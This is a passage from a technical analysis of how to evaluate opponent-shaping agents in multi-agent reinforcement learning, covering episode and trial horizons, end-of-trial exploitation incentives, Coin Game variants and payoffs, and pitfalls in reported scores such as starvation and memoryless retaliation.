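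Reciprocator came last of five in Lee and colleagues' Coin Game trials, which may have been too short for its effect to appear. According to Lee and colleagues, the effect appears after about 25 episodes in the original Coin Game experiments, but their own trials have 16 episodes, each half as long. Reciprocator therefore had 256 steps of each game in which to influence its co-player, compared with about 800 before the effect appeared in the original. Lee and colleagues flag the result for this reason, and the ranking is weak evidence of how Reciprocator would do with more time.

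Even when a trial is long enough for shaping to be worthwhile, the shaper does best to exploit the co-player's current policy in the last episode, just as a player facing tit-for-tat does best to defect on the last step. The trial ends before the co-player's updated policy plays, so the shaper gains nothing by influencing that update. However, a naive co-player starts each trial afresh and can't anticipate the exploitation, so it won't defect early to protect itself.

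If the co-player learns slowly, the shaper has an incentive to defect well before the last episode. Suppose the co-player has learned to cooperate unconditionally, and keeps cooperating for five episodes after the shaper switches to constant defection, then defects for good. With ten-step episodes, the shaper earns 10 points more in each of those five episodes than it would from continued mutual cooperation, and 10 points less in each episode after them. The shaper therefore does best by defecting for the last five episodes, nearly a third of a 16-episode trial.

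Neither Lu and colleagues, Khan and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues report a test for end-of-trial exploitation, so the case for it rests on incentives. SHAPER does turn to exploitation when its co-player stops learning partway through a trial, which shows that it can respond to the same incentive. Whether a shaper can see the end coming depends on its design:

- In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, M-FOS reads only the two players' latest policies and has no memory. It can't distinguish episode 99 from episode 50 if the policies are the same.
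- In the Coin Game, M-FOS is recurrent and the trial has 16 episodes, so counting them is feasible.
- SHAPER keeps its memory throughout a trial and could count in principle, but a trial of 500 episodes with 128 steps each has 64,000 steps, which is a lot for a small network to keep track of.
- Lee and colleagues train special opponents to exploit DUOS and tell them what fraction of the trial has passed. Those opponents can time a betrayal exactly.

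A shaper may exploit its opponent late in a trial for reasons other than the approaching end. M-FOS, for example, switches between cooperation and defection against slow naive learners well before the end. A tester can check whether the approaching end is the cause by changing the trial's length without retraining the shaper. If the shaper is counting episodes, it will stop cooperating at the episode where its training trials ended and lose reward in the rest of a longer trial.

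### How much length has mattered in practice

Episode length determines which kind of memory a test measures. When Khan and colleagues cleared SHAPER's memory between episodes of Matching Pennies, its score fell from 0.5 to 0.0 with two-step episodes but stayed at 0.5 with hundred-step ones. In a two-step episode, an agent without memory of earlier episodes sees only one move by its co-player before making its final choice. It also starts every episode in the same state, so the co-player effectively faces a fixed strategy and can learn a reply to it. In a hundred-step episode, the agent can estimate how often the co-player plays heads to within about five percentage points and still have time to use the estimate. The co-player could have held any agent to 0 by learning to choose at random, but evidently it didn't.

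A tester who wants to show that a shaper tracks its co-player across episodes should therefore use short episodes in Matching Pennies, since a high score with long ones doesn't require it. In the prisoner's dilemma the same two-step length would remove the reward for reciprocity. No single length suits both games. (The results table in the paper labels the cleared version "w/o History", while the text calls it "w/o Context". The text describes the experiment correctly.)

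Changing the episode and trial length can also have a large effect on raw scores. When Lee and colleagues checked their copy of SHAPER, they took a model trained on 100 episodes of 100 steps and ran it in their tournament format of 50 episodes of 20 steps. Its reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 3.63 to 2.67 a round. Mutual cooperation pays 3 in this version, so a reader who saw only one of the scores could take the model for an exploiter or think it had failed, depending on the format.

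Part of the loss comes from training for the wrong length. Lee and colleagues trained three new models in the short format and required them to recover at least half of the lost reward, which meant reaching 3.15. The models averaged 2.97, recovering less than a third of the lost reward, and only one reached the threshold. In Matching Pennies, the retrained models easily passed the equivalent thresholds in both roles. The remaining loss in the prisoner's dilemma may come from the short format itself, which gives the co-player half as many updates, or from the training budget, since these models trained for 1,000 generations and the original paper lists 5,000. The comparison changed both lengths together, so it can't show which one caused the loss.

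Rankings also change with trial length. Lee and colleagues scored their matrix-game tournaments after 10 and after 50 matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the final version of DUOS came first both times, but an earlier version, which had not yet trained against the exploiting opponents, was third after 10 matches and first after 50. In Chicken, the final version fell from second after 10 matches to third after 50.

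DUOS trains on a longer horizon than it plays on. Its training objective uses the exact game with $\gamma=0.96$, which puts 44% of the weight on rounds after the twentieth, but tournament matches last twenty rounds and weight them equally. This probably matters less for DUOS than it would for SHAPER, because DUOS plays a memory-one policy that can't adapt to the end of a match. The objective avoids depending on one trial length by averaging performance over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates. An early policy therefore counts about sixteen times as much as one from the second half of the trial, which puts rules that teach well but slowly at a disadvantage.

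### Running a trial past its normal end

Khan and colleagues also lengthened trials to find out what a co-player would learn with more time. They extended the trials until rewards settled, which took 5,000 episodes in the Coin Game and 1,000 in the grid-world matrix games. The table gives rewards per episode, with the shaper's first. M-FOS is the version trained by evolution strategies, which try random changes to the network and keep those that score well.

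| Agent facing a naive learner | Coin Game, main result | Coin Game, extended | Grid-world prisoner's dilemma, main result | Grid-world prisoner's dilemma, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, -3.35 | 5.21, -4.84 | 22.44, 21.49 | 21.94, 22.40 |
| M-FOS | 3.13, 2.27 | 3.12, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 | 14.69, 24.93 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, -4.17 | 5.38, -3.31 | 16.16, 24.35 | 15.43, 25.43 |

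No co-player escaped the shaping when given more time to learn. In the grid-world prisoner's dilemma, all three shapers did slightly worse and all three co-players slightly better, as expected if the learners were still improving their replies. In the Coin Game, SHAPER's co-player did worse, while the Good Shepherd's recovered part of its loss.

These figures also suggest that SHAPER did not learn to betray its co-player at the end of a normal trial in the grid-world prisoner's dilemma. If it had, the co-player should have started defecting afterwards, and both rewards should have fallen sharply. SHAPER's reward fell by only 0.5, and the co-player's rose. The Coin Game is less informative because SHAPER already exploits its co-player there, so there is little cooperation to end.

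The extension was modest in the grid-world games, where the listed training trials have 500 episodes. The normal length for the Coin Game is probably 600, although the paper's list of settings puts that figure under Matching Pennies because the captions seem to be misplaced. The extended results for the grid-world version of Matching Pennies add no information, because the average rewards for all six pairings are identical in the main and extended tables. Either every pairing had already settled completely or both tables report the same runs.

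### A procedure for setting the horizons

1. **Work out the thresholds for the payoffs in use.** Find the discount below which defection beats cooperation against tit-for-tat, allowing for the number of steps a reply takes. Then choose an episode long enough that the gain from one free defection, divided by the number of steps, is smaller than the differences in score that the test needs to detect.

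2. **Measure how fast the co-player learns before choosing the trial length.** Pair it with a fixed tit-for-tat player and count the episodes until its policy settles. The trial should be several times as long. If a method from another paper is in the comparison, check how many episodes and steps it needed there.

3. **Change one horizon at a time.** Keep the number of episodes fixed and run, say, 20, 50 and 100 steps, then fix the steps and vary the episodes. Do the same with each discount. At each setting, test the existing shaper unchanged and also a shaper retrained for that setting. The difference between them shows how much of a lost score comes from training for another length.

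4. **Make the end unpredictable.** Ending the episode with probability 0.05 after each step gives 20 steps on average, and the number of steps already played reveals nothing about how many are left. It also makes future reward less certain, in the same way as multiplying the discount factor by 0.95, so 0.96 becomes 0.91 in effect. Drawing a length evenly from a range is weaker, since an agent that has nearly reached the upper limit knows that the end is close. Trials need the same treatment. If the code requires a fixed length, the tester can train the shaper on trials of 60 episodes and score only the first 50, which moves any final betrayal out of the scored part unless the co-player learns very slowly.

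5. **Run some trials well past the length used in training.** A sudden drop in both players' rewards just after the old end is a sign that the shaper was counting.

6. **Report both players' rewards for every episode.** One number can hide a good deal. Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS averaged 3.96 a round over the trial but 4.39 in the last match, and either could appear in a paper as its score. Some agents never settle at all. In sampled play against a naive learner, Zhou and colleagues found that Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rises and falls repeatedly. Its extra reward fades once the co-player becomes predictable, it begins to defect, the co-player defects in return, and the extra reward comes back. A score from a single moment would depend on where in that cycle the tester stopped.

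The horizontal axis of such a curve needs a clear unit. Zhou and colleagues plot Reciprocator and M-FOS on the same graph but with separate horizontal axes, one in episodes for Reciprocator and one in trials of 16 episodes for M-FOS. A reader who misses the second axis will underestimate the number of episodes M-FOS trained on by a factor of 16.

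## The Coin Game: rules, versions and scoring

The Coin Game turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of movement. Two players, red and blue, share a small grid with red and blue coins. On each step, both players move at the same time, by at most one cell. A player who lands on a coin of either colour collects it and earns 1 point. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Another coin then appears on a random cell. A cooperative player collects only coins of its own colour, while a defecting player collects any coin it can reach.

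### How the game came into use

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) introduced the game, under the name Coins, in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They used it to study how an agent that meets an unknown partner for a single game can maintain cooperation without being exploited, not to study shaping.

The agent first learns two policies by playing against itself. It learns a selfish policy, which takes every coin, when each copy earns its own points, and a cooperative policy, which takes only matching coins, when each copy earns the sum of both players' points. It then starts the game against its partner with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, the agent estimates how much the partner gained compared with the move a cooperator would have made. Once the accumulated gains pass a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for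 long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating. The agent tracks gains rather than moves because several different routes to a coin can be equally cooperative.

The board in that paper was 5×5. The same researchers, Peysakhovich and Lerer, used an 8×8 board in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (2017) and warned that the payoffs were not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the grid was larger.

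Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the Coin Game in the same year, and the game became the usual next step after matrix games. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS on a 3×3 board. They left out LOLA's later, sampled form because earlier work had found that it achieved no significant results even in a simplified version of the game with a fully cooperative reward. Khan and colleagues then built a version in the pax software library. Lee and colleagues still used that version in 2026, as the only game in their tournament that involved movement.

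The Coin Game is still used partly because it runs fast. Using *JaxMARL*, their library of multi-agent environments, Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) ran 10,000 copies in parallel at 40 million steps a second with random actions, compared with 20,000 steps a second for a single copy of the original code. But they recommend other environments for testing agents with mixed motives, because Khan and colleagues had found flaws in the Coin Game.

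### Why it is a prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs are easiest to see in an idealised game where the players collect exactly one coin per step, red and blue coins are equally likely, and each player has an even chance of getting a coin that both want.

Two cooperators each collect only the coins of their own colour, which are half the total, and average 0.5 points per step. Two defectors also collect half the coins each, but each loses 2 points for every coin of its colour that the other takes. Those coins are a quarter of the total, so each defector averages 0. A defector playing against a cooperator collects all the coins of its own colour and half of the cooperator's, or three quarters of the total, and averages 0.75. The cooperator collects the remaining quarter but loses 2 points for each of its coins that the defector takes, so it averages -0.25.

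Actual versions usually treat ties differently. In the versions by Khan and colleagues, Rutherford and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues, two players who reach a coin at the same time both collect it. Each earns 1, but the coin's owner also loses 2 and so ends up with -1. The right-hand column shows what the payoffs would be if every contested coin ended this way.

| Pairing | Contested coin goes to either player with equal chance | Both players collect a contested coin |
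|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Lone defector, victim | 0.75, -0.25 | 1, -0.5 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Doubling the numbers in the right-hand column and subtracting 2 gives -1, 0, -3 and -2, the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that Lu and colleagues use. The other column is a milder dilemma, in which defecting raises a player's own payoff by 0.25 and lowers the other player's by 0.75. That is a ratio of one to three, compared with one to two in the right-hand column.

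The lone defector's payoff depends on who wins the contested coins. If the defector gets a share $q$ of its victim's coins and the victim gets the rest, then

$$\text{defector}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12 q,\qquad \text{victim}=\tfrac12-\tfrac32 q .$$

An even contest means $q=\tfrac12$. A defector that always arrives first has $q=1$, which gives the defector 1 and the victim -1, so a payoff table that lists 1 instead of 0.75 for the lone defector is not necessarily wrong. The victim's payoff shows which assumption the table uses. It is -0.5 if both players collect each contested coin, and -1 if the defector wins every race.

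Peysakhovich and Lerer score strategies with three quantities taken from such payoffs. SelfMatch is what a strategy earns against a copy of itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector would earn against the same opponent. IncentC is what a partner earns by cooperating with the strategy, minus what the partner would earn by defecting. Three familiar strategies score as follows with the even-chance payoffs, ignoring the opening moves of a long game.

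| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | -0.25 |
| Reciprocate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

IncentC is the most relevant of the three to shaping, because a positive value means that a co-player has a reason to learn cooperation.

### Versions of the game

The name "Coin Game" covers a family of environments, and a paper's short description often omits some of the settings below.

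| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Board | 5×5 in Lerer and Peysakhovich; 8×8 in Peysakhovich and Lerer; 3×3 in Lu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues |
| Edges | Wrap-around in Khan and colleagues, Rutherford and colleagues and Lee and colleagues; walls are the alternative |
| Coins on the board | One red and one blue in Lee and colleagues; a single coin of random colour is the alternative |
| Actions | Four moves in M-FOS's own code; four moves and "stay" in Lee and colleagues |
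| Penalty to the owner | 2 in all the versions since M-FOS listed here |
| Simultaneous pick-up | Both players collect the coin in Khan and colleagues, Rutherford and colleagues and Lee and colleagues |
| View | Khan and colleagues tried a global and a player-centred one |
| Steps per episode | 16 in Lu and colleagues; 16, of which 15 can earn reward, in Lee and colleagues; 32 for Reciprocator |

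The view affects how easily an untrained agent learns. On a board with wrap-around edges, shifting both players and both coins by one cell leaves the game effectively unchanged. These positions look the same in a player-centred view, but a network given a global view has to learn them separately. Khan and colleagues found that the player-centred view helped co-players learn against agents that had already trained.

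In the pax version, the sixteenth and last step of an episode applies the players' moves and resets the board, but gives neither player a reward. Dividing an episode's total reward by 16 instead of 15 therefore lowers every per-step score by about 6%.

### Why raw scores are not comparable

Board size and the number of coins limit the reward that cooperation can earn. On a 3×3 board with wrap-around edges, a new coin is under the player with probability 1/9, and one or two moves away with probability 4/9 each. A player that can stay put to collect a coin underfoot needs 13/9 (about 1.44) steps per coin on average. The same calculation for the other boards gives the best possible reward per step for each of two cooperators. It assumes that every board has wrap-around edges and that a new coin appears in time for the next move.

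| Board | Average steps to a coin | One coin on the board | One coin of each colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.44 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 5×5 | 2.44 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 8×8 | 4.02 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Real cooperators would score slightly below the figures in the right-hand column, because they sometimes have to wait when both coins are on the same cell. Even so, the score for perfect cooperation is more than five times as high in one version as in another. A score of 0.2 would be close to ideal on a 5×5 board with one coin but poor on a 3×3 board with two.

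The second coin also reduces the incentive to defect. When the board has only one coin, a cooperator has nothing to collect while that coin belongs to the other player, so a fast defector can nearly double the number of coins it collects by ignoring colour. With two coins, a cooperator always has one of its own to collect. A defector can rarely collect more than one coin a step, so ignoring colour adds at most about 0.3 to the 0.69 it could earn by collecting only its own colour.

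Lee and colleagues trained DUOS and M-FOS specifically to play copies of themselves. Over a trial, DUOS averaged 0.075 per rewarded step and M-FOS averaged 0.073, about a ninth of what two perfect cooperators could earn in that version. The agents may have collected few coins, or many coins of the wrong colour, and the reward doesn't show which.

Papers also report scores in different units. Lu and colleagues give the total reward for a trial of 16 episodes, which Lee and colleagues count as 240 rewarded steps. Khan and colleagues give reward per episode, and Lee and colleagues give reward per rewarded step. The table converts the results for M-FOS against a naive learner to Lee and colleagues' unit, assuming that Khan and colleagues' episodes also have 15 rewarded steps. Each pair lists the M-FOS score first.

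| Test | Score as printed | Per paid step |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 44.26, -24.62 | 0.18, -0.10 |
| Khan and colleagues, trained with PPO | 0.94, -0.23 | 0.06, -0.02 |
| Khan and colleagues, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13, 2.27 | 0.21, 0.15 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.411, -0.447 | 0.41, -0.45 |

The conversion removes the largest differences but leaves much unexplained. M-FOS earns nearly seven times as much reward in one test as in another, and its co-player's reward is positive in one test and negative in the other three. These tests differ in training method and trial length as well as in the game itself. Khan and colleagues, for instance, report rewards after the rewards have stabilised, while the other two papers include the early episodes, when the co-player has barely begun to learn.

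Lee and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the game, because they trained M-FOS in the same way in its own four-action code and in their five-action version. Its return over a trial was 70.89 with four actions and averaged 98.2 with five. The option to stay put probably accounts for little of the difference, since it raises the limit for a cooperator on a 3×3 board by only about 8%. Chance may account for more, because there were only three runs of each version and the five-action runs ranged from 75.94 to 113.55.

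Testers can make a score easier to interpret by measuring the payoffs of the version they use. This takes two scripted players, one that walks to the nearest coin and one that walks only to coins of its own colour. Lee and colleagues already use such players as training partners for DUOS. Pairing them in every combination gives measured values for the four idealised payoffs, so readers can see where a trained agent falls between mutual greed and mutual restraint.

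### What to report beside reward

The rules tie reward to simple counts. If a player collects $n$ coins in an episode and the other player collects $m$ coins of the first player's colour, the first player's reward is

$$R=n-2m .$$

A player can score 4 by collecting four coins and losing none, or by collecting ten and losing three. The two players' rewards add up to the number of matching pick-ups minus the number of non-matching ones. The formula also limits what unreported pick-up counts could be. SHAPER's co-player averaged -3.35 per episode, so SHAPER must have taken an average of at least 1.7 of the co-player's coins per episode, and more if the co-player collected any coins.

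**Coins collected per episode** shows how well each player moves around the board. Papers should report it for both players in every episode, so that readers can see when an expert has kept a beginner from collecting coins.

**The own-coin rate** is the share of an agent's collected coins that are its own colour. A player that ignores colour should score about 0.5 if both colours are equally easy to reach. Lu and colleagues plot this rate for the naive learner over a trial, and it rises when the learner plays M-FOS. A small rise is weak evidence of shaping, however, because the rate also varies when naive learners play each other. In two such control runs by Lee and colleagues, it was 0.473 and 0.531. In the same check, the rate averaged 0.617 for naive learners that played Reciprocator.

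The own-coin rate also depends on which coins the other player leaves behind. If a shaper quickly takes every coin of its own colour, its co-player will collect mostly matching coins even if it has not learned to prefer them. A rate based on one or two coins is also very noisy, so adding up the coins from many episodes before dividing is better than averaging the rates of single episodes.

**State visits** show the order of events, which totals do not show. Khan and colleagues label each state with one letter per player, the shaper's first. A player's letter is S at the start of an episode, C if the last coin it collected was its own, and D if that coin was the other player's. This gives nine states: SS, SC, SD, CS, DS, CC, CD, DC and DD. Lee and colleagues use the same nine states as input to DUOS's learning rule.

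An invented episode with 15 paid steps shows how the count works. Each step belongs to the state that the earlier pick-ups have produced.

| Steps | State | What happens on the last of these steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | SS | Co-player takes its own coin |
| 4–5 | SC | Shaper takes the co-player's coin |
| 6–10 | DC | Shaper takes its own coin |
| 11–13 | CC | Both reach the shaper's coin together |
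| 14–15 | CD | Episode ends |

On step 8 the co-player takes another coin of its own, which leaves the state at DC. Both players finish with a reward of 1, three coins and an own-coin rate of two thirds, so none of those measures distinguishes them. The states do distinguish them, because the players spend five steps in DC and two in CD, and the shaper is the first to take the other's coin.

The same record gives a rough equivalent of a memory-one policy if the tester calculates, for each state, what share of the shaper's next pick-ups were its own colour. Khan and colleagues found that SHAPER took its own coin 15% of the time from SS and 25% of the time from SC, after the co-player had shown restraint. They conclude that SHAPER tests whether a co-player is exploitable and adjusts to what it finds. As the trial went on, SHAPER and its co-player spent more time in DC, where SHAPER took its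 own coin about 25% of the time. They interpret these pick-ups as occasional rewards that keep the co-player from defecting altogether.

They also report that early in the trial the pair spent more time in CS (18%) than in DS (15%), and they take this as evidence that SHAPER was teaching its co-player to prefer its own colour. This is hard to reconcile with the 15% figure for SS, because a shaper that usually begins by taking the other player's coin should enter DS far more often than CS. Both figures can be right if visits to CS last longer, or if SHAPER's opening behaviour changed during the trial. Papers should therefore specify whether they count steps spent in a state or arrivals in it, and which episodes they include.

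The difference between 15% and 25% may also have a simpler cause, the positions of the coins. When the co-player takes its own coin, that coin, which the shaper might have been heading for, moves to a random position, while the shaper's coin stays where it was. So a player that ignores colour would probably also take its own coin more often from SC than from SS. Running the scripted nearest-coin player against the same co-players would show how much of the difference comes from the coins' positions.

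## How a high Coin Game score can arise without the intended skill

A player can win the Coin Game by a wide margin just by being faster than its co-player. Suppose both players ignore colour, so that half of each player's coins belong to the other. If the shaper collects ten coins in an episode and the co-player collects two, the shaper earns 10 points, loses 2 for the one coin of its colour that the co-player took, and finishes with 8. The co-player earns 2, loses 10 and finishes with -8. With $n$ coins for the shaper and $k$ for the co-player, the rewards are

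$$R_{\text{shaper}}=n-k,\qquad R_{\text{co-player}}=k-n .$$

A tester should therefore expect rewards of equal size and opposite sign when a fast player meets a slow one and both collect coins regardless of colour. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS earned 0.41 per rewarded step against a naive learner, which earned -0.45. When they ran M-FOS in its own four-action game, the rewards over a trial were 70.89 and -75.00. Both results are consistent with an agent that collects more coins than its co-player but has no influence on what the co-player learns.

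The reward totals don't prove which coins each agent picked up, because different mixtures of pick-ups can give the same totals. But if M-FOS ignored colour and had taught its co-player to leave M-FOS's coins alone, the two rewards would add up to more than zero, because most of the coins the co-player picked up would be its own colour.

### Starvation

By taking every coin first, a shaper can prevent a naive learner from catching up through practice. The learner tries different moves and repeats those that brought more reward, but if it almost never reaches a coin, its moves barely affect its reward. It still loses 2 points whenever the shaper takes one of its coins, but these losses teach it very little because they happen whatever it does.

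Khan and colleagues found that a shaper could hinder an untrained co-player's learning by picking up all the coins before the co-player could reach them. Training can encourage this behaviour, because a shaper's score is its total reward over the trial and taking every coin earns reward from the first episode. This behaviour isn't possible in a matrix game, where both players get a payoff at every step and neither can stop the other from choosing an action.

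A low coin count for the co-player is the sign of starvation. Zhou and colleagues counted the coins that naive learners collected against different partners and found far fewer against M-FOS. They concluded that M-FOS used its head start to suppress the co-player's learning rather than shape it towards cooperation. When a naive learner played against Reciprocator, both players collected coins at close to the best possible pace, and the naive learner changed its colour preference. Reciprocator starts each run untrained, so it has no head start to exploit. It is Zhou and colleagues' own method, but others can easily check a coin count.

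Khan and colleagues addressed this problem with the player-centred view described earlier. They called a learner competent if it collected about as many coins as one that had trained beside a stationary partner. They then trained new learners against a fully trained naive learner and against two kinds of greedy player, one labelled "good" and the other "evil". With the player-centred view, the new learners came to collect roughly as many coins per episode as these opponents.

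This fix helps the beginner but doesn't remove the expert's head start, so testers still need to report the shaper's coin counts. Testers could also let each co-player practise moving around a board with coins but no other player before the trial starts. That would separate learning to move from learning whose coins to leave, although the co-player would then start the trial with a tendency to take every coin it can reach.

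Speed does not fully explain the scores in Khan and colleagues' main results, which use the repaired view. The table gives rewards per episode against a naive learner, and the last column is matching pick-ups minus non-matching ones.

| Agent | Agent's reward | Co-player's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63 | -3.35 | 1.28 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | -4.17 | 1.27 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
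| Another naive learner | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

If both players ignored colour, the sums would be close to zero. The sum for M-FOS is well above zero and above the sum for two naive learners, so at least one player in that pairing shows restraint. The sums for SHAPER and the Good Shepherd exceed the naive pair's by only about half a coin per episode. However, SHAPER takes mostly its co-player's coins in several of the states that Khan and colleagues measured, which lowers the sum and could hide much of the co-player's restraint.

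### A board that reveals the past

In the same table, the Good Shepherd outscored SHAPER, even though it has no memory and SHAPER remembers the whole trial. This surprised Khan and colleagues. The Good Shepherd's network has 688 parameters, compared with 2,272 for SHAPER. In the sampled prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER scored higher.

The size of the lead is uncertain. The Good Shepherd also has the higher median score, 4.48 to 3.46, but each median is about one point below the corresponding mean. Khan and colleagues give standard deviations of about 0.6 for these means. The mean and median of the same numbers can't differ by more than one standard deviation, so the two sets of results can't both correctly describe the same runs.

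Khan and colleagues explain that an agent without memory can retaliate in the Coin Game because the current board often contains evidence of earlier moves. In their example, both players and a coin are on the same cell. After the opening, this can happen only if both players have just reached the same coin and its replacement, which has the same colour, has appeared underneath them. If the replacement is red, the agent can tell from the board that the blue player has just taken a red coin and therefore defected.

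The same board can also occur by chance at the start of an episode. In the version that Lee and colleagues describe, the two players and two coins start independently on any of nine cells, and a collected coin reappears on any of them.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both players and one given coin start together | 1/81, or 1.2% |
| Both players start together with at least one coin | 17/729, or 2.3% |
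| Both players and both coins start together | 1/729, or 0.14% |
| A collected coin reappears where the players took it | 1/9, or 11% |

Both players and a given coin start in the same cell with probability 1/81, because the second player and the coin each have a 1/9 chance of starting in the first player's cell. The probability that both players and both coins start in the same cell is 1/729.

Khan and colleagues put the chance that all objects start on one square at 0.12%. That is close to the figure for four objects, but their example needs only three, two players and one coin. They may have meant 1.2% and misplaced the decimal point. The difference matters a little because an agent without memory can't distinguish an opening board from a later one, so it will sometimes infer a defection that never happened.

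The clue is still fairly reliable. If the players contest one coin per episode on average, this board arises 0.11 times per episode from contested coins and 0.023 times from opening positions, so about five in six such boards follow a defection.

This board is also rare, because the replacement for a contested coin appears on a different cell eight times in nine, and a player that takes a coin alone never produces this board. If the Good Shepherd relies on the board for most of its decisions, it must also use weaker clues from other positions. For example, two players on one cell without a coin may have just contested one or may have met by accident.

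Khan and colleagues support their explanation with the scores and the example board, but they don't report whether the Good Shepherd plays differently when it sees such a board. Its score could also come from fast, greedy play that needs neither memory nor clues, though one result counts against this. A fully trained naive learner, playing a fixed policy against the same kind of beginner, earned only 0.70 per episode, so ordinary practice at the game doesn't explain a score of 5.44.

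A tester could check whether a high score depends on reading past moves from the board by moving both players and both coins to random cells after every pick-up. The new board would hold no evidence of who took the last coin, so an agent without memory could not reciprocate, while a recurrent agent still could. If the Good Shepherd kept its score after retraining on this version, its success would have to come from something other than reading past moves. A milder change, which stops coins from reappearing where a player has just collected one, removes the clearest clue but leaves weaker ones.

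A comparison on any version of the game should include a memoryless agent. If it scores as well as the recurrent agents, the test doesn't measure memory. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own Coin Game results and say they lacked the computing power to run the larger grid-world games that require agents to use history.

### Cooperation without reciprocity

Two agents that collect only their own colour earn the highest joint reward in the game, but this doesn't show that either would respond to a defection, because each may have learned to ignore coins of the other colour. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reserve the term "reciprocity-based cooperation" for agents that cooperate if, and only if, the others do. They don't regard unconditional cooperation as a good outcome of learning, because it gives a selfish co-player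 no reason to cooperate. Such a co-player learns to defect, since taking the cooperator's coins brings extra reward and no punishment.

Self-play scores can't distinguish a reciprocator from an unconditional cooperator. A reciprocator paired with its own copy never sees a defection, so it never retaliates and collects the same coins as an unconditional cooperator would. The two agents behave differently only when their partner defects.

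Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on a 3×3 board in *LOQA*. Their method, also called LOQA, assumes that a co-player chooses actions according to the reward it expects from each, and the method tries to change those expectations. A pair of unconditional cooperators averaged 0.35 a step, which equals the limit calculated earlier for one coin on that board size. The table compares LOQA with three simple strategies.

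| Player | Against its own kind | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes only its own colour | 0.35 | about -0.17 to -0.35 |
| Takes any coin | about 0 | about 0 |
| Ideal reciprocator | 0.35 | about 0 |
| LOQA | 0.3 | -0.05 |

The figures for LOQA and the pair of unconditional cooperators are measured. The others are estimated by scaling the idealised payoffs to the same rate of collection. The range in the top row depends on who gets the contested coins. LOQA's -0.05 is much better than an unconditional cooperator could expect, and its 0.3 is much better than a defector would earn. Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, scored -0.03 against the constant defector.

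Neither column is enough alone, because an agent that takes every coin also does well against a defector. Even both together don't establish reciprocity, because an agent that had learned to recognise and cooperate only with copies of itself would pass both tests. Playing it against an unconditional cooperator would reveal this, since a reciprocator should cooperate with such a partner and this agent would defect.

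Passing all three tests would still not show that an agent shapes its opponents. Aghajohari and colleagues evaluated agents that had finished training, so the result describes a policy and not its effect on a learner. Zhou and colleagues similarly object that LOQA has only been shown to shape other LOQA agents during self-play. Reciprocity could give a naive learner a reason to cooperate, but a tester would need to pair the learner with LOQA to find out whether it learns to cooperate.

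The distinction also affects how to read LOLA's early results. Foerster and colleagues used recurrent networks in the Coin Game, and Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity when a neural network chooses the moves. With such networks, LOLA often ended in permanent defection even in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

LOLA's update depends on the particular weights that produce a policy, so two networks that behave identically but have different weights can behave differently after an update. POLA (proximal LOLA) limits how far the behaviour itself can move in one update, so in its ideal form the choice of weights doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues report that practical versions of POLA learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA.

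Aghajohari and colleagues name only POLA and M-FOS, not LOLA, as earlier methods they know of that produce reciprocal cooperation in the Coin Game. Zhou and colleagues cite a reward of about 2 per 32 steps for the version of LOLA that models its opponent, compared with about 8 for a pair of Reciprocators. These rewards aren't directly comparable, because the original LOLA game has one coin on the board at a time and Zhou and colleagues describe a game with two. These papers give little reason to treat matching pick-ups by LOLA agents as evidence of reciprocity.

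A training method can also penalize unconditional cooperation from the start. Aghajohari and colleagues describe an earlier method of theirs, Best Response Shaping, in which an agent trains against a "detective" that approximates the best reply to the agent's policy. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to take all its coins, so this training gives the agent an incentive to learn to retaliate.

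### When control runs pass the test

The own-coin rate can mislead even when the tester measures it in a learning co-player. Before Lee and colleagues entered Reciprocator in their Coin Game tournament, they checked whether it could raise a naive learner's own-coin rate. They set three conditions in advance:

- the rate had to reach 0.52 in at least three of four runs;
- the average over the four runs had to reach 0.56;
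- in control runs where two naive learners played each other, the rate could not exceed 0.52.

Reciprocator easily met its own conditions, with a rate above 0.52 in all four runs. But one of the two control runs, which paired learners with no shaper present, reached 0.531 and also met the threshold for a single run. Lee and colleagues therefore called the check uninformative and flagged Reciprocator's result.

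This decision was sound under rules fixed in advance, although the numbers lean towards a real effect. The Reciprocator average of 0.617 is 0.086 above the higher of the two control runs. Two runs are too few to show how much the rate varies by chance, so a rate of 0.6 could be very unusual or fairly common. Running twenty or thirty more naive pairs would answer this, and would take little compute in a game this small.

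Even a clear rise would not show whether the co-player had learned to reciprocate or to take only coins of its own colour whatever its partner does. A tester can find out by freezing the co-player at the end of the trial and pairing it with a constant defector. The shaper could easily exploit an unconditional cooperator, so this test also shows whether the shaper has left its co-player better or worse prepared for other partners.

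### An ordinary learner in third place

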